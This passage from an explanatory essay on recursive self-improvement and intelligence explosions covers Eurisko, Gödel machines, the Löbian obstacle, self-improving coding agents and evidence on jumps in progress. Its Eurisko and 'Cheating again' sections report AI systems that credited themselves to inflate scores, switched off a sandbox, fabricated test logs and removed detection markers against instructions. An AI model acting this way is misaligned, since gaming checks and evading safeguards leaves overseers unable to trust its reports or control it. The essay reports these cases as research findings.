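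They then assumed that an idea has to work in the largest models, so what matters is how many experiments near that size a firm can afford, rather than how many calculations. The largest models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive, even though each calculation became cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more large experiments.

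The same data therefore imply either that computing is hardly a bottleneck or that it is an almost complete one. Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis on parts of the data and with other measures of wages and computing, and the gap between the two estimates remained. In one check, which adjusted the price of computing, the higher estimate fell to 0.89. An estimate below 1 technically makes computing a bottleneck, but with equal weights 0.89 would still allow effort to rise more than 200-fold.

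Each version has a serious problem. If the simple one were right, adding the size of the largest models to the calculation should not have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely. The other version requires data on how many large experiments each firm could run, which Whitfill and Wu did not have. Based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every firm in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of possible large experiments at a constant, and they acknowledge that it could make their estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

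Separate evidence suggests that gains from better algorithms depend on model size. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that improvements in initial training raised efficiency 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. If the best new algorithms help only when models keep growing, AI on fixed hardware would gain less from them than past progress suggests. But researchers may have found such algorithms because they were working with ever larger models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at small scale, though nobody knows how many exist.

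Cunningham and colleagues suggest that firms could measure σ more directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips or both.

### What the growth equation leaves out

In this model AI becomes more numerous but not smarter, because A measures efficiency and R counts copies. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the result a labour explosion and treats it as a rough lower bound, since AI could also do research that makes it more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the two effects. One parameter gives the extra AI research that each chip can supply as technology improves, and another gives how fast the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. The tasks depend on one another, so if that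 share does not shrink, more and more copies work on tasks that AI can already do, while the tasks that only people can do hold up the research. The model deliberately ignores limits on computing.

The equation also allows progress to be arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. A robot factory's productivity will not double in ten minutes however many engineers join it today, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. Similarly, some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but do not shorten each run.

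Trammell therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. Better tools for dividing and combining work can raise the limit:

- If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual conclusions hold.
- If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than the technology itself, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation makes progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

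In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed hardware, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share all their records, but they also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and recording the group size at which additional agents stop helping.

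The length of a round also limits the most extreme curves. In the table of doublings, the tenth takes nine hours at an r of 2. If every doubling needed a training run of at least a month, all ten would take about 17 months instead of 12. At an r of 1.2, this limit would change nothing because even the tenth doubling takes longer than a month. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the rounds shrink towards zero. Growth with rounds of fixed length can still be faster than exponential if each round brings a large enough gain, and even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into every year.

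Every real curve eventually flattens. The limits could come from neural network design, silicon chips, a lack of training data or physics. Measuring r today doesn't reveal how far away these limits are, and some parts of the work are already close to their limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that run calculations on chips, which can improve only twofold if they already achieve 50% of what the hardware can do.

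AI may also be good at improving only some parts of a system, in which case the other parts would limit the total gain, as with the programmer's faster code search. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, unless AI learned to improve the other parts or someone found a method that did not need them.

New methods of that kind fit the equation poorly. Stockfish's largest jump came in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions. Erdil and colleagues allowed for sudden jumps when they fitted their model, but jumps of that size were still rare in the histories it simulated.

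## What have programs that rewrite themselves achieved?

The idea behind Stockfish's largest jump came from its human developers. Researchers have built programs that change themselves, and these are the closest thing to a direct test of Yudkowsky's claims about recursion. Several made large gains on narrow tasks, but none set off a lasting acceleration, though they stopped for different reasons.

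### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat's Eurisko grew out of the failure of an earlier program, AM, which looked for interesting ideas in mathematics. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "look at extreme cases". It got as far as arithmetic and prime numbers. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that after about 200 discoveries, the share of good new concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat had written AM's heuristics for sets, but by then it was working on numbers. He therefore designed Eurisko to invent heuristics as well as concepts.

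This took Lenat about six years. He explains in *EURISKO* that AM had worked partly by luck. It made small changes to short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp, and such pieces often correspond to meaningful mathematics. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets gives another sensible concept. But a heuristic consisted of two large blocks of code, some more than a page long, and almost any small change made it useless. Lenat therefore divided each heuristic among dozens of labelled slots. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and changes began to produce heuristics that worked.

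Eurisko stored heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so it could apply them to one another and to themselves. It could also define new kinds of slot and edit parts of its own code. It rated most things by a "worth" between 0 and 1,000, which rose or fell with results.

One of Eurisko's heuristics was to generalize anything that had often succeeded. Eurisko applied this to a second heuristic by changing "and" to "or" in the quick test of whether that heuristic was relevant. The new version passed the test much more often but was relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, two of which survived in some form. This is recursion on a small scale, because a failed change improved the way the program chose later changes.

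Recursion took a lot of effort, however. Lenat estimated that testing a heuristic takes about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because the program may have to use the heuristic to create a dozen concepts and then test those. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 of them interesting. Only 11 were valuable new heuristics, and none of those was both powerful and specific to sets or numbers.

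Eurisko's changes to its own code had mixed results. It found that one Lisp test for equality was a stricter version of another, and it tried swapping the two throughout its code. Most swaps in one direction were useless and most in the other caused bugs, but a few improved the code. Lenat had also made the main control loop editable so that Eurisko could redesign it, but he wrote that those edits "always resulted in bugs".

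### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which each player has a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships. A fleet can have up to 100 ships, with about 50 choices to make for each. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the rules by hand, along with a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko then varied the fleet and simulated battles between the versions. It turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules, which guided the next changes. One rule was to prefer solutions that are nearly, but not quite, extreme. The process took 1,300 hours of computer time and, by Johnson's account, some 10,000 battles.

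Eurisko's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It also included a tiny ship that almost nothing could hit. Eurisko discovered the value of such ships when a lifeboat from an otherwise defeated fleet survived round after round. The fleet won the 1981 national tournament, although Lenat had never played the game before. The organizers changed the rules, and in 1982 Eurisko won again with a very different fleet. Lenat told Johnson that the organizers then threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, so he stayed away.

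Lenat admitted that Eurisko had found loopholes in the game and no general principles of naval design. For example, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 people, which was still enough. Lenat chose the game partly because few people had explored it. Eurisko found little in mathematics, which people had explored for centuries.

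Every 12 hours or so, Lenat looked through Eurisko's results, removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the tournament win and Eurisko 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. So the victories are good evidence that a program can find surprising designs, but much weaker evidence that it can keep improving without help.

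### The heuristic that credited itself

One of the first heuristics Eurisko created soon reached a worth of nearly 999 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a promising conjecture. Lenat was excited at first, though he couldn't see what the heuristic did that was so useful.

This kind of cheating was hard to prevent because the heuristics could modify all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat added. Eurisko had started with almost nothing that Yudkowsky would call a protected level, but Lenat eventually had to write a small amount of code that the rest of the program could not modify. Without it, the program could raise its scores without getting better at anything.

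Another heuristic was a rule to delete all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible. Fortunately, it was machine-made itself, and Eurisko deleted it among the first.

### Why Eurisko stopped

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and that it was in one sense more recursive than either humans or natural selection. He thought it stopped making progress because its improvements led to too few further improvements. Its changes were either blind or followed simple rules, and it lacked insight.

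In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) argued that such programs had too little knowledge to learn much. People mostly learn at the edge of what they already know, for example by noticing that a new problem resembles an old one. The more they know, the more such connections they can make. He estimated that even the largest learning programs had about ten thousand pieces of knowledge, while a six-year-old has about a billion. Cyc, his remedy, had about half a million entries in 1989. He expected it to learn mostly by itself from around the end of 1994, but people went on entering knowledge by hand long after that.

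The two explanations overlap, since someone who knows more about programs is also better at guessing which changes will help. Lenat's 1983 article suggests a more specific cause. Eurisko did well when small changes to its code often produced meaningful results and it could test them easily by simulation. Its control loop met neither condition. More knowledge of programming might have helped with that, but it is not clear that more facts about the world would have.

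For decades nobody could test how far Eurisko would get without regular pruning, because its code was missing. In 2023 a hobbyist using the name White_Flame described finding the code in a public archive of old Stanford files (*Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*). A version published by seveno4 (*EURISKO*) runs under a revived form of the original Lisp system, so the test is now possible.

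### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

Eurisko kept changes that seemed to work, so it could also keep a heuristic that only looked useful. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a design for a program that would change itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. The design is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

The machine's code has two parts that run side by side. One deals with the world, and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs. It starts with axioms that describe:

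- how the hardware carries out each instruction,
- the machine's own initial code, including the proof searcher,
- whatever its designers know about the environment, which may include probabilities,
- the goal, as a formula for expected future reward that counts the cost of computing.

The proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof of one particular kind of statement, the target theorem. Let u be expected future reward. The theorem is then

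u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep the present program running).

Once the searcher has proved this and checked that there is still time to act, the machine runs the new program, which may replace any of the old software, including the proof searcher. The machine does not have to calculate either value of u exactly. For example, it might prove that making a subroutine twice as fast is worth the few moments the change takes, without calculating how much reward it will receive over its lifetime.

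Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem shows that a machine with consistent, true axioms will not accept a small improvement that rules out a larger one later if waiting would be better. A machine that keeps its present program goes on searching, so the value on the right-hand side already includes every better rewrite it might find later. If waiting were better, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not prove it. The same reasoning covers later rewrites, because the proof must account for how this change will affect them.

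"Globally optimal" here means only that, given the machine's axioms and goal, switching now is better than waiting for the present searcher to find something else. A different first searcher might have found a much better program, and the axioms might describe the world badly. The machine could also become less intelligent. If pressing one lever forever earned the most reward, it might delete its proof searcher to press the lever faster.

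### Why nobody has built a useful one

The first difficulty is the size of the search. The machine tries out short programs that write proofs, and gives each program w a probability P(w) in advance. It works in rounds. In round i, it runs every program whose probability is at least 2^(−i), for at most 2^i × P(w) steps. A program that needs f steps to write its proof therefore finishes after a total of roughly

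f / P(w)

steps of searching.

Suppose the programming language has ten instructions, all equally likely, and the right program is 20 instructions long. P(w) is then 10^(−20). If the program needs 1,000 steps, the search takes about 10²³ steps, or about three million years on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. These numbers are invented, and a well-chosen starting bias could greatly reduce them. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal in its "order of complexity" because the factor 1/P(w) stays the same however hard the problem is. The search is optimal in this sense no matter how large that factor is. The machine could rewrite its searcher to reduce the factor, but it would first have to find a proof using the original, slow searcher.

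The second difficulty is that many useful changes can't be proved useful. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. In practice, the larger obstacle is probably that nobody has axioms for the real world that would prove a particular change to a program will help. Schmidhuber thought this should not worry us, because if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either". But programmers improve software all the time without such proofs, by trying a change and measuring the result. Schmidhuber had built learners that did something similar and undid changes that had not led to faster reward, but he considered the Gödel machine theoretically much more powerful.

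In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber acknowledged that practical implementations did not yet exist and would probably need a careful choice of axioms and first searcher. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, judged this kind of search infeasible in practice. He knew of no working software that became better at improving itself over many rounds, and considered it an open problem whether any system can deliberately invent one more capable than itself.

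### Can a system prove that its successor is trustworthy?

A self-improving system that relies on proof has a further problem, which comes from a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose an AI takes an action only when it can prove that the action is safe, and it wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. The AI doesn't know which actions the successor will consider, because it is building the successor to handle decisions it hasn't worked out itself. So it wants to establish in general that any action the successor proves to be safe is in fact safe.

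If the successor uses the same axioms, the AI has to trust its own proof system. Löb's theorem implies that it can't do so in general. If a system can prove that P is true whenever P is provable in that system, then it can already prove P. So it can't establish that a proof of P would be reliable unless it can already prove P.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency:

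1. Suppose a system S proves "if S proves P, then P is true".
2. Add the assumption that P is false, and call the larger system T.
3. T can now conclude that S does not prove P.
4. This amounts to saying that T is consistent, because adding "P is false" to S leads to a contradiction exactly when S proves P.
5. So T has proved its own consistency, which by Gödel's result means that T is inconsistent.
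6. S therefore proves P.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the "Löbian obstacle" in a 2013 paper on self-modifying AI. One way around it is to give the successor weaker axioms, which the stronger system can prove sound. But then each generation can prove less than the one before. An AI that started with a stack of 100 such systems could approve only about 100 successors.

The obstacle also applies to the Gödel machine when the value of a rewrite depends on what the new version will later prove. The machine can still compare two versions of a subroutine that provably give the same answers and choose the faster one, because it can do so without deciding whether its own proofs are true. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, which people may reasonably believe but the machine cannot prove from those axioms.

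The theorem rules out one kind of certainty, but it doesn't make self-improvement impossible. People trust their future selves and one another without proof, and a system can likewise approve a successor that is probably good, at the risk of approving a bad one.

### Testing instead of proving

Researchers who returned to self-modifying programs in the 2020s mostly gave up proof and went back to trial and error. Language models also gave them at least part of what both Yudkowsky and Lenat thought Eurisko lacked. These models are trained on a huge amount of writing about programming, so the changes they suggest are much better than random ones.

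A coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the ordinary program around the model that supplies tools, instructions and a working procedure. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) points out that such an agent can improve by changing either one. Most of the systems below change only the scaffold. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) requires self-improvement to involve a lasting change in how the agent handles later tasks, so editing code, which agents do routinely, is not enough by itself.

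Eric Zelikman and colleagues built an early self-rewriting program, the Self-Taught Optimizer, in 2023. It started as a short program that asked a language model for several improved versions of another program, scored them and returned the best. The researchers then gave this program its own code to improve, and judged each new version by how well it improved programs for other tasks. With GPT-4 as the model, the program got better over several rounds, and its new versions used established search methods such as genetic algorithms. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the same process made the program worse.

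Later agents worked on realistic software. Researchers usually tested them on SWE-bench or Polyglot. SWE-bench is a set of real problems from public software projects, which an agent solves by changing the code so that hidden tests pass. Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in several languages.

| System (2025) | Test | Start | Best | Reported cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A Self-Improving Coding Agent | Sample of SWE-bench | 17% | 53% | About $7,000 for 15 rounds |
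| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench | 20% | 50% | About $22,000 and two weeks for 80 rounds |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% | |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 60 SWE-bench problems | 40% | 56.7% | 517 hours of processor time |

The scores are not directly comparable, because the systems used different models and different sets of problems.

In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, by Maxime Robeyns and colleagues, the best version of the agent so far edits the agent's code to produce the next version. The researchers scored each version on its results, cost and running time. Most of the gains came from better tools for editing files and finding the right place in a large codebase. The agent improved very little on mathematics and science questions, apparently because the underlying model already did about as well without a scaffold.

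The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but uses test results instead of proofs. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it keeps an archive of the agents it has produced and creates new ones from them in a branching tree, so an agent with a mediocre score can still become the ancestor of a very good one. The first agent had only two basic tools. Its descendants could view part of a file at a time, replace a few lines instead of the whole file, and make several attempts and choose between them.

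### How much of the gain came from recursion?

Zhang and colleagues tested this by letting the original agent make all the changes, so its improved descendants never helped design later ones. Scores still rose, but by less. In a second test, they kept self-modification but removed the archive, so each agent could build only on the latest version. These agents also did much worse, because a bad change early on held back every later version. Some of the gain therefore came from improving the improver, but a good deal came from a search that could build on earlier versions as well as the latest.

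The first comparison matters most for Yudkowsky's argument because it measures the benefit of having the improved agent make the next improvements, which Eurisko's history can't show. But the test favours recursion, because the agent's task and its method of self-improvement require nearly the same skill. An agent that gets better at fixing other people's software should also get better at changing its own.

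Wenyi Wang and colleagues, who developed the Huxley-Gödel Machine, found that an agent's own score poorly predicted how good its descendants would become. Their system therefore judges an agent by the results of all its descendants, a measure that *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* calls "clade-level metaproductivity". (A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants.) In their comparison, the system solved 56.7% of the 60 problems, against 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, a difference of only two problems. The saving in processor time is more impressive, as it used 517 hours where the older system used 1,231.

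These gains are also less impressive given their low starting points, because a bare agent that rises from 20% to 50% has mostly caught up with scaffolds that people had already designed. Better models also improved scores faster than better scaffolds did. In November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 81% of a standard set of SWE-bench problems with a simple scaffold.

This also suggests why systems that rewrite only their scaffold level off. The language model proposes and carries out every change and does most of the reasoning on each task, but the model itself never changes. In Yudkowsky's terms, it is the protected level. A better scaffold can use more of the model's ability or combine several attempts, but once it does this well, further changes to the scaffold add little.

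But the improvements do carry over to other models. When Zhang and colleagues took an agent that had developed around Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ran it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the problems, while the original scaffold solved 19% with the same model. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose from 23% to 33%. The agents had evidently found ways of working that were generally useful.

### Cheating again

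These systems have the same weakness as Eurisko. The Self-Taught Optimizer ran its experiments inside a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to stop code from doing damage. In under 1% of cases, GPT-4 proposed code that switched the sandbox off.

Some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents wrote fake records of tests they had never run, then took those records as proof that their code worked. The researchers had the system try to reduce such fabrications, which they detected using special markers in the agents' logs. One agent got a perfect score without solving the underlying problem by removing the markers, even though its instructions told it not to.

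People can easily spot simple cheating of this kind when they read the logs of a small experiment. It becomes more serious over a long series of rewrites, because each version inherits behaviour from an earlier one that was kept because of a misleading score. Protecting some code from being rewritten, as in Eurisko, is still a reasonable precaution, but it works only if the protected code measures the right thing.

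### The 2026 successors

In a branching search, an agent on one branch can't use a discovery made on another. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) addresses this by evolving groups of agents rather than individuals, with the members of each group sharing their experience. The groups took an average of 1.4 rounds to repair bugs in their own scaffolds, compared with 5 for earlier self-evolving methods. The gains again carried over to different coding models.

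Another approach is to change the agent more often. Live-SWE-Agent develops new tools for itself while it works on a software problem, without a separate series of rounds beforehand. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes it as the first of its kind.

Testing is usually the most expensive step, since every candidate has to attempt many tasks. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* presents ELITE, a system that builds new agents without running the candidates on tasks. It reasons about how each agent's code works and combines useful mechanisms into the next agent. This is a little closer to Schmidhuber's idea, although the reasoning is informal and proves nothing. Rounds could become much shorter and cheaper if this reasoning is reliable, but otherwise errors could build up over several generations before any test reveals them.

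### Changing the model itself

A system that improves its own language model can get past the limit that a fixed model sets. Adam Zweiger and colleagues tried this directly in Self-Adapting Language Models (2025). Their model reads a passage, writes study notes and trains on them, which changes its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The researchers reward it for notes that lead to better answers. It correctly answered 47% of questions about the passages without seeing them, compared with 33.5% after training on the original text alone. But as it studied more passages, it began to forget the earlier ones. A scaffold is easier to change safely, because an agent can replace one tool and leave the others untouched.

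AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a less direct example. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best programs become the starting point for further changes. Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up one of the calculations in Gemini's own training. It found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller pieces, which made that calculation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve took days to do work that would normally take engineers months. It also made another calculation, used in many language models, up to 32.5% faster.

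Gemini helped to speed up the training of later Gemini models, so this is a real loop, but a very weak one. By the same calculation as for Yudkowsky's compiler, a 1% gain that feeds back in proportion would level off at about 1.01%. People can get further gains by giving AlphaEvolve new parts of the process to work on, provided that a computer can score the results. But each piece of code can be improved only so much, and Google still had to train the next model, which takes months, before the loop could repeat.

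## Do gains come from a few deep insights or many small ones?

AlphaEvolve sped up one calculation by finding a better way to divide it. Yudkowsky expected the largest jumps to come instead from discoveries that make many problems easier at once. Hanson thought such discoveries were too rare to account for much of the progress in AI. There is now a fair amount of evidence about where past gains came from, and a little about whether AI systems can have research insights of their own.

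### What an insight does

Yudkowsky's standard example of an insight was calculus. Newton used it to explain gravity, but anyone who understands it can also apply it to flowing heat or a hanging chain. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky illustrated the lack of an insight with a parable about creatures that evolve arithmetic. They first evolve the ability to add 5, which solves some of their problems, and later a separate ability to add 6 to odd numbers. More special cases follow, until these cover nearly everything in the creatures' environment. General addition would then no longer help them survive, so they never evolve it.

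He thought human brains might contain something similar, since most people can see at a glance that there are four objects on a table but need a moment to count seven.

Some products of evolution are closer to insights. The ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, can make a far wider range of proteins than it did when it first evolved. This made every later adaptation that needed a new protein easier to reach. But evolution still had to search for each of those proteins, while a person with a powerful insight can often apply it to a problem and get the answer with hardly any search.

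In a cascade, one solution makes the next one feasible, as farming did for writing. An insight is knowledge of why a solution works, which people can apply to problems that have little else in common with the original one. Suppose a field has 1,000 problems that each take ten days, or 10,000 days in all. If researchers spend 500 days finding a general method that reduces each problem to one day, they finish in 1,500 days. They solve no problems during the first 500 days, then solve them ten times as fast as they could have without the method.

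Because the same insight can't be repeated for another speedup, the researchers would need a different one to go even faster. The first may help them find it, as major insights often have, but there may also be no more to find.

Insight can also change how much improvement extra effort brings. In 2008 a reader, Michael Vassar, pointed out that people seem to improve steadily as they study chess for longer, whereas a search program needs exponentially more time for each equal gain. Yudkowsky did not find this strange, writing that Deep Blue searched through possible moves, while Garry Kasparov, the champion it had beaten, searched through regularities in the game.

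He therefore expected a jump when an AI becomes able to do AI theory, because it could then understand why some designs work rather than just try out changes. He guessed, without much confidence, that this would happen around when AI architecture could handle what human minds handle. He also thought that human programmers with an insight into intelligence might suddenly get ahead of those without it, though how long they could keep that lead is a separate question.

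In the exchanges that Hanson and Yudkowsky collected, Yudkowsky estimated that about ten insights were missing, and said that perhaps only one or two important ones were needed. He also thought a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind about as smart as a human's, so on his view AI researchers mainly lacked ideas.

### Hanson's many small pieces

Hanson agreed that some insights are much larger than others, but thought the large ones were rare. He wrote that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which a large community of builders and users gradually accumulates. He believed that AI's successes had mostly come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale.

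In *How Different AGI Software*, Hanson extended his argument about whole economies to AI. He argued that an AI able to do nearly all the mental work in an economy would need a range of abilities more like a nation's than a firm's, so one invention should make little difference to it. Some people expected a few ideas to be enough to build such an AI. Hanson asked them to collect data on software innovations and show that some kinds of AI software improve in unusually large steps.

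A commenter gave a small example from Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. The winning program had gained about 400 rating points in a year. A couple of changes were worth about 80 points each, a few were worth 25 to 35, and many were smaller. Roughly 40% of the gain came from two changes, which falls between the two men's views.

In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson suggested a larger test. Important papers get more citations, so a field that advances in a few big steps should have unusually uneven citation counts. When researchers divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, most fields had the same distribution. Hanson expected recent machine learning to have it too. He told AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, that by this measure academic progress is not lumpy in any field.

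Citations may be a poor measure, however. Hanson recognized that they might reflect an advance's rank within its field rather than its absolute size. The biggest advance of the year would then get about the same share of citations whether it was enormous or slightly better than the rest. People also tend to cite papers that others already cite, which could produce similar curves in very different fields.

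One reader objected to the contrast between small pieces and big jumps. The first nuclear bomb needed many improvements, none of which produced a working bomb by itself. The maximum yield stayed at zero until someone put them all together, and then it was 22 kilotons. Many small pieces can therefore cause a jump, as with Yudkowsky's last gear, so a jump does not prove that someone had a deep insight.

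### How often do technologies jump?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020, is the broadest survey of sudden progress. The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump and collected historical figures for related measures, such as the longest bridge span. They then calculated how many years early each new record arrived. For example, suppose a measure was 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention now raises it to 800. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the record is 95 years early.

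They called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years of earlier progress, and robust if it clearly broke the previous trend.

| What they counted | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Trends with a jump of at least 10 years | 20 |
| Trends with a large, robust jump | 12 |
| Jumps of at least 10 years | 88 |
| Large jumps | 39 |
| Large, robust jumps | 14 |
| Events that caused the large, robust jumps | 10 |

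Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, deliberately studied trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and reports that large, robust jumps made up only 14% of total progress on average. Jumps are probably less common in ordinary technologies. Another survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. These figures support Hanson's view, although jumps were more common than Grace had expected.

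Most of the ten events in the AI Impacts survey also had little to do with insight. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's ship the *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and as far as Grace could tell, Brunel built it because he thought it would be good. Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, and perhaps no earlier gun had done so because nobody had wanted to sacrifice so much accuracy for range. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but they could not break the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one could fly the whole way.

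New basic science played a clear part in two of the events. Nuclear weapons released about 2,000 times as much energy for their weight as the best earlier explosives. In 1987, a material carried electricity without resistance at over 90 kelvin, although physicists had thought the leading theory ruled out such superconductivity above about 30. The George Washington Bridge may be a third case, because its designers relied on a new theory of how bridges bear loads.

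The survey included two measures of AI performance, and neither jumped ahead of its trend by ten years or more. Chess ratings rose very smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that convinced much of the field to adopt deep learning in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition. This is weak evidence because that trend covered just two earlier years, but it suggests that an advance can change a field's direction without putting results far ahead of the trend.

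### Taking language models apart

Researchers can test more directly how much each idea contributed to AI by removing it. Anson Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

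Researchers took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same standard. Most replacements changed the computing required by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older network, but the actual gain was 7.9-fold.

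Gundlach and colleagues got a different result when they trained models of different sizes. They compared the transformer, the design that has dominated language models since soon after its invention in 2017, with the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolated these results to the amount of computing typical of notable models in 2023, which is less than the most powerful models used.

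| Change | Gain in efficiency | Equivalent doublings | Share of doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 1.9 | 16% |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6-fold | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 11.7 | 100% |

The second row refers to a correction of advice that Jared Kaplan and colleagues gave developers in 2020, which was to use extra computing power mostly for larger models. Two years later, researchers who built a model called Chinchilla found that training data should grow as fast as model size.

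The gains required both insight and scale. A single idea accounts for nearly three quarters of the total, which seems to support Yudkowsky, but most of the benefit came only as developers spent more on computing. By these estimates, the transformer's lead over the LSTM slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in computing. For very small training runs, all the algorithmic progress combined was only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware in a typical decade.

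It also means that efficiency can appear to rise without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a transformer variant that is twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at any size. If developers keep training larger versions of it, its efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays constant relative to an ordinary transformer.

The 352-fold figure depends on a long extrapolation from experiments whose largest model had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The transformer and the change in data balance still accounted for most of the total when the researchers varied the difference between the two curves by 25% in either direction. But the gap might narrow if researchers tuned large LSTMs as carefully as they have tuned transformers. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate, perhaps partly because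 the experiments did not test better training data.

Much of the gain may have come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in models with improvements in data between 2019 and 2025. The older data came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newer collections draw on the whole internet, and their makers train separate programs to predict which pages will improve a model. Patel and Han write that their result, taken naively, implies that most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data engineering. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most software progress may be due to data quality.

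This does not contradict the estimate for the transformer, since researchers already had that architecture by 2019. One large idea may have come first, followed by years of work on extracting and filtering text. That later work is much closer to what Hanson described.

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, so recent progress is unlikely to consist only of running the transformer on more hardware. Gundlach and colleagues' study stops at 2023 and leaves out newer methods, such as training models to reason at length. But strong algorithmic progress could come from one great idea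 or from thousands of small ones. Kaplan also called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which makes sense if researchers find and test ideas by running experiments.

### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero and GPT-4

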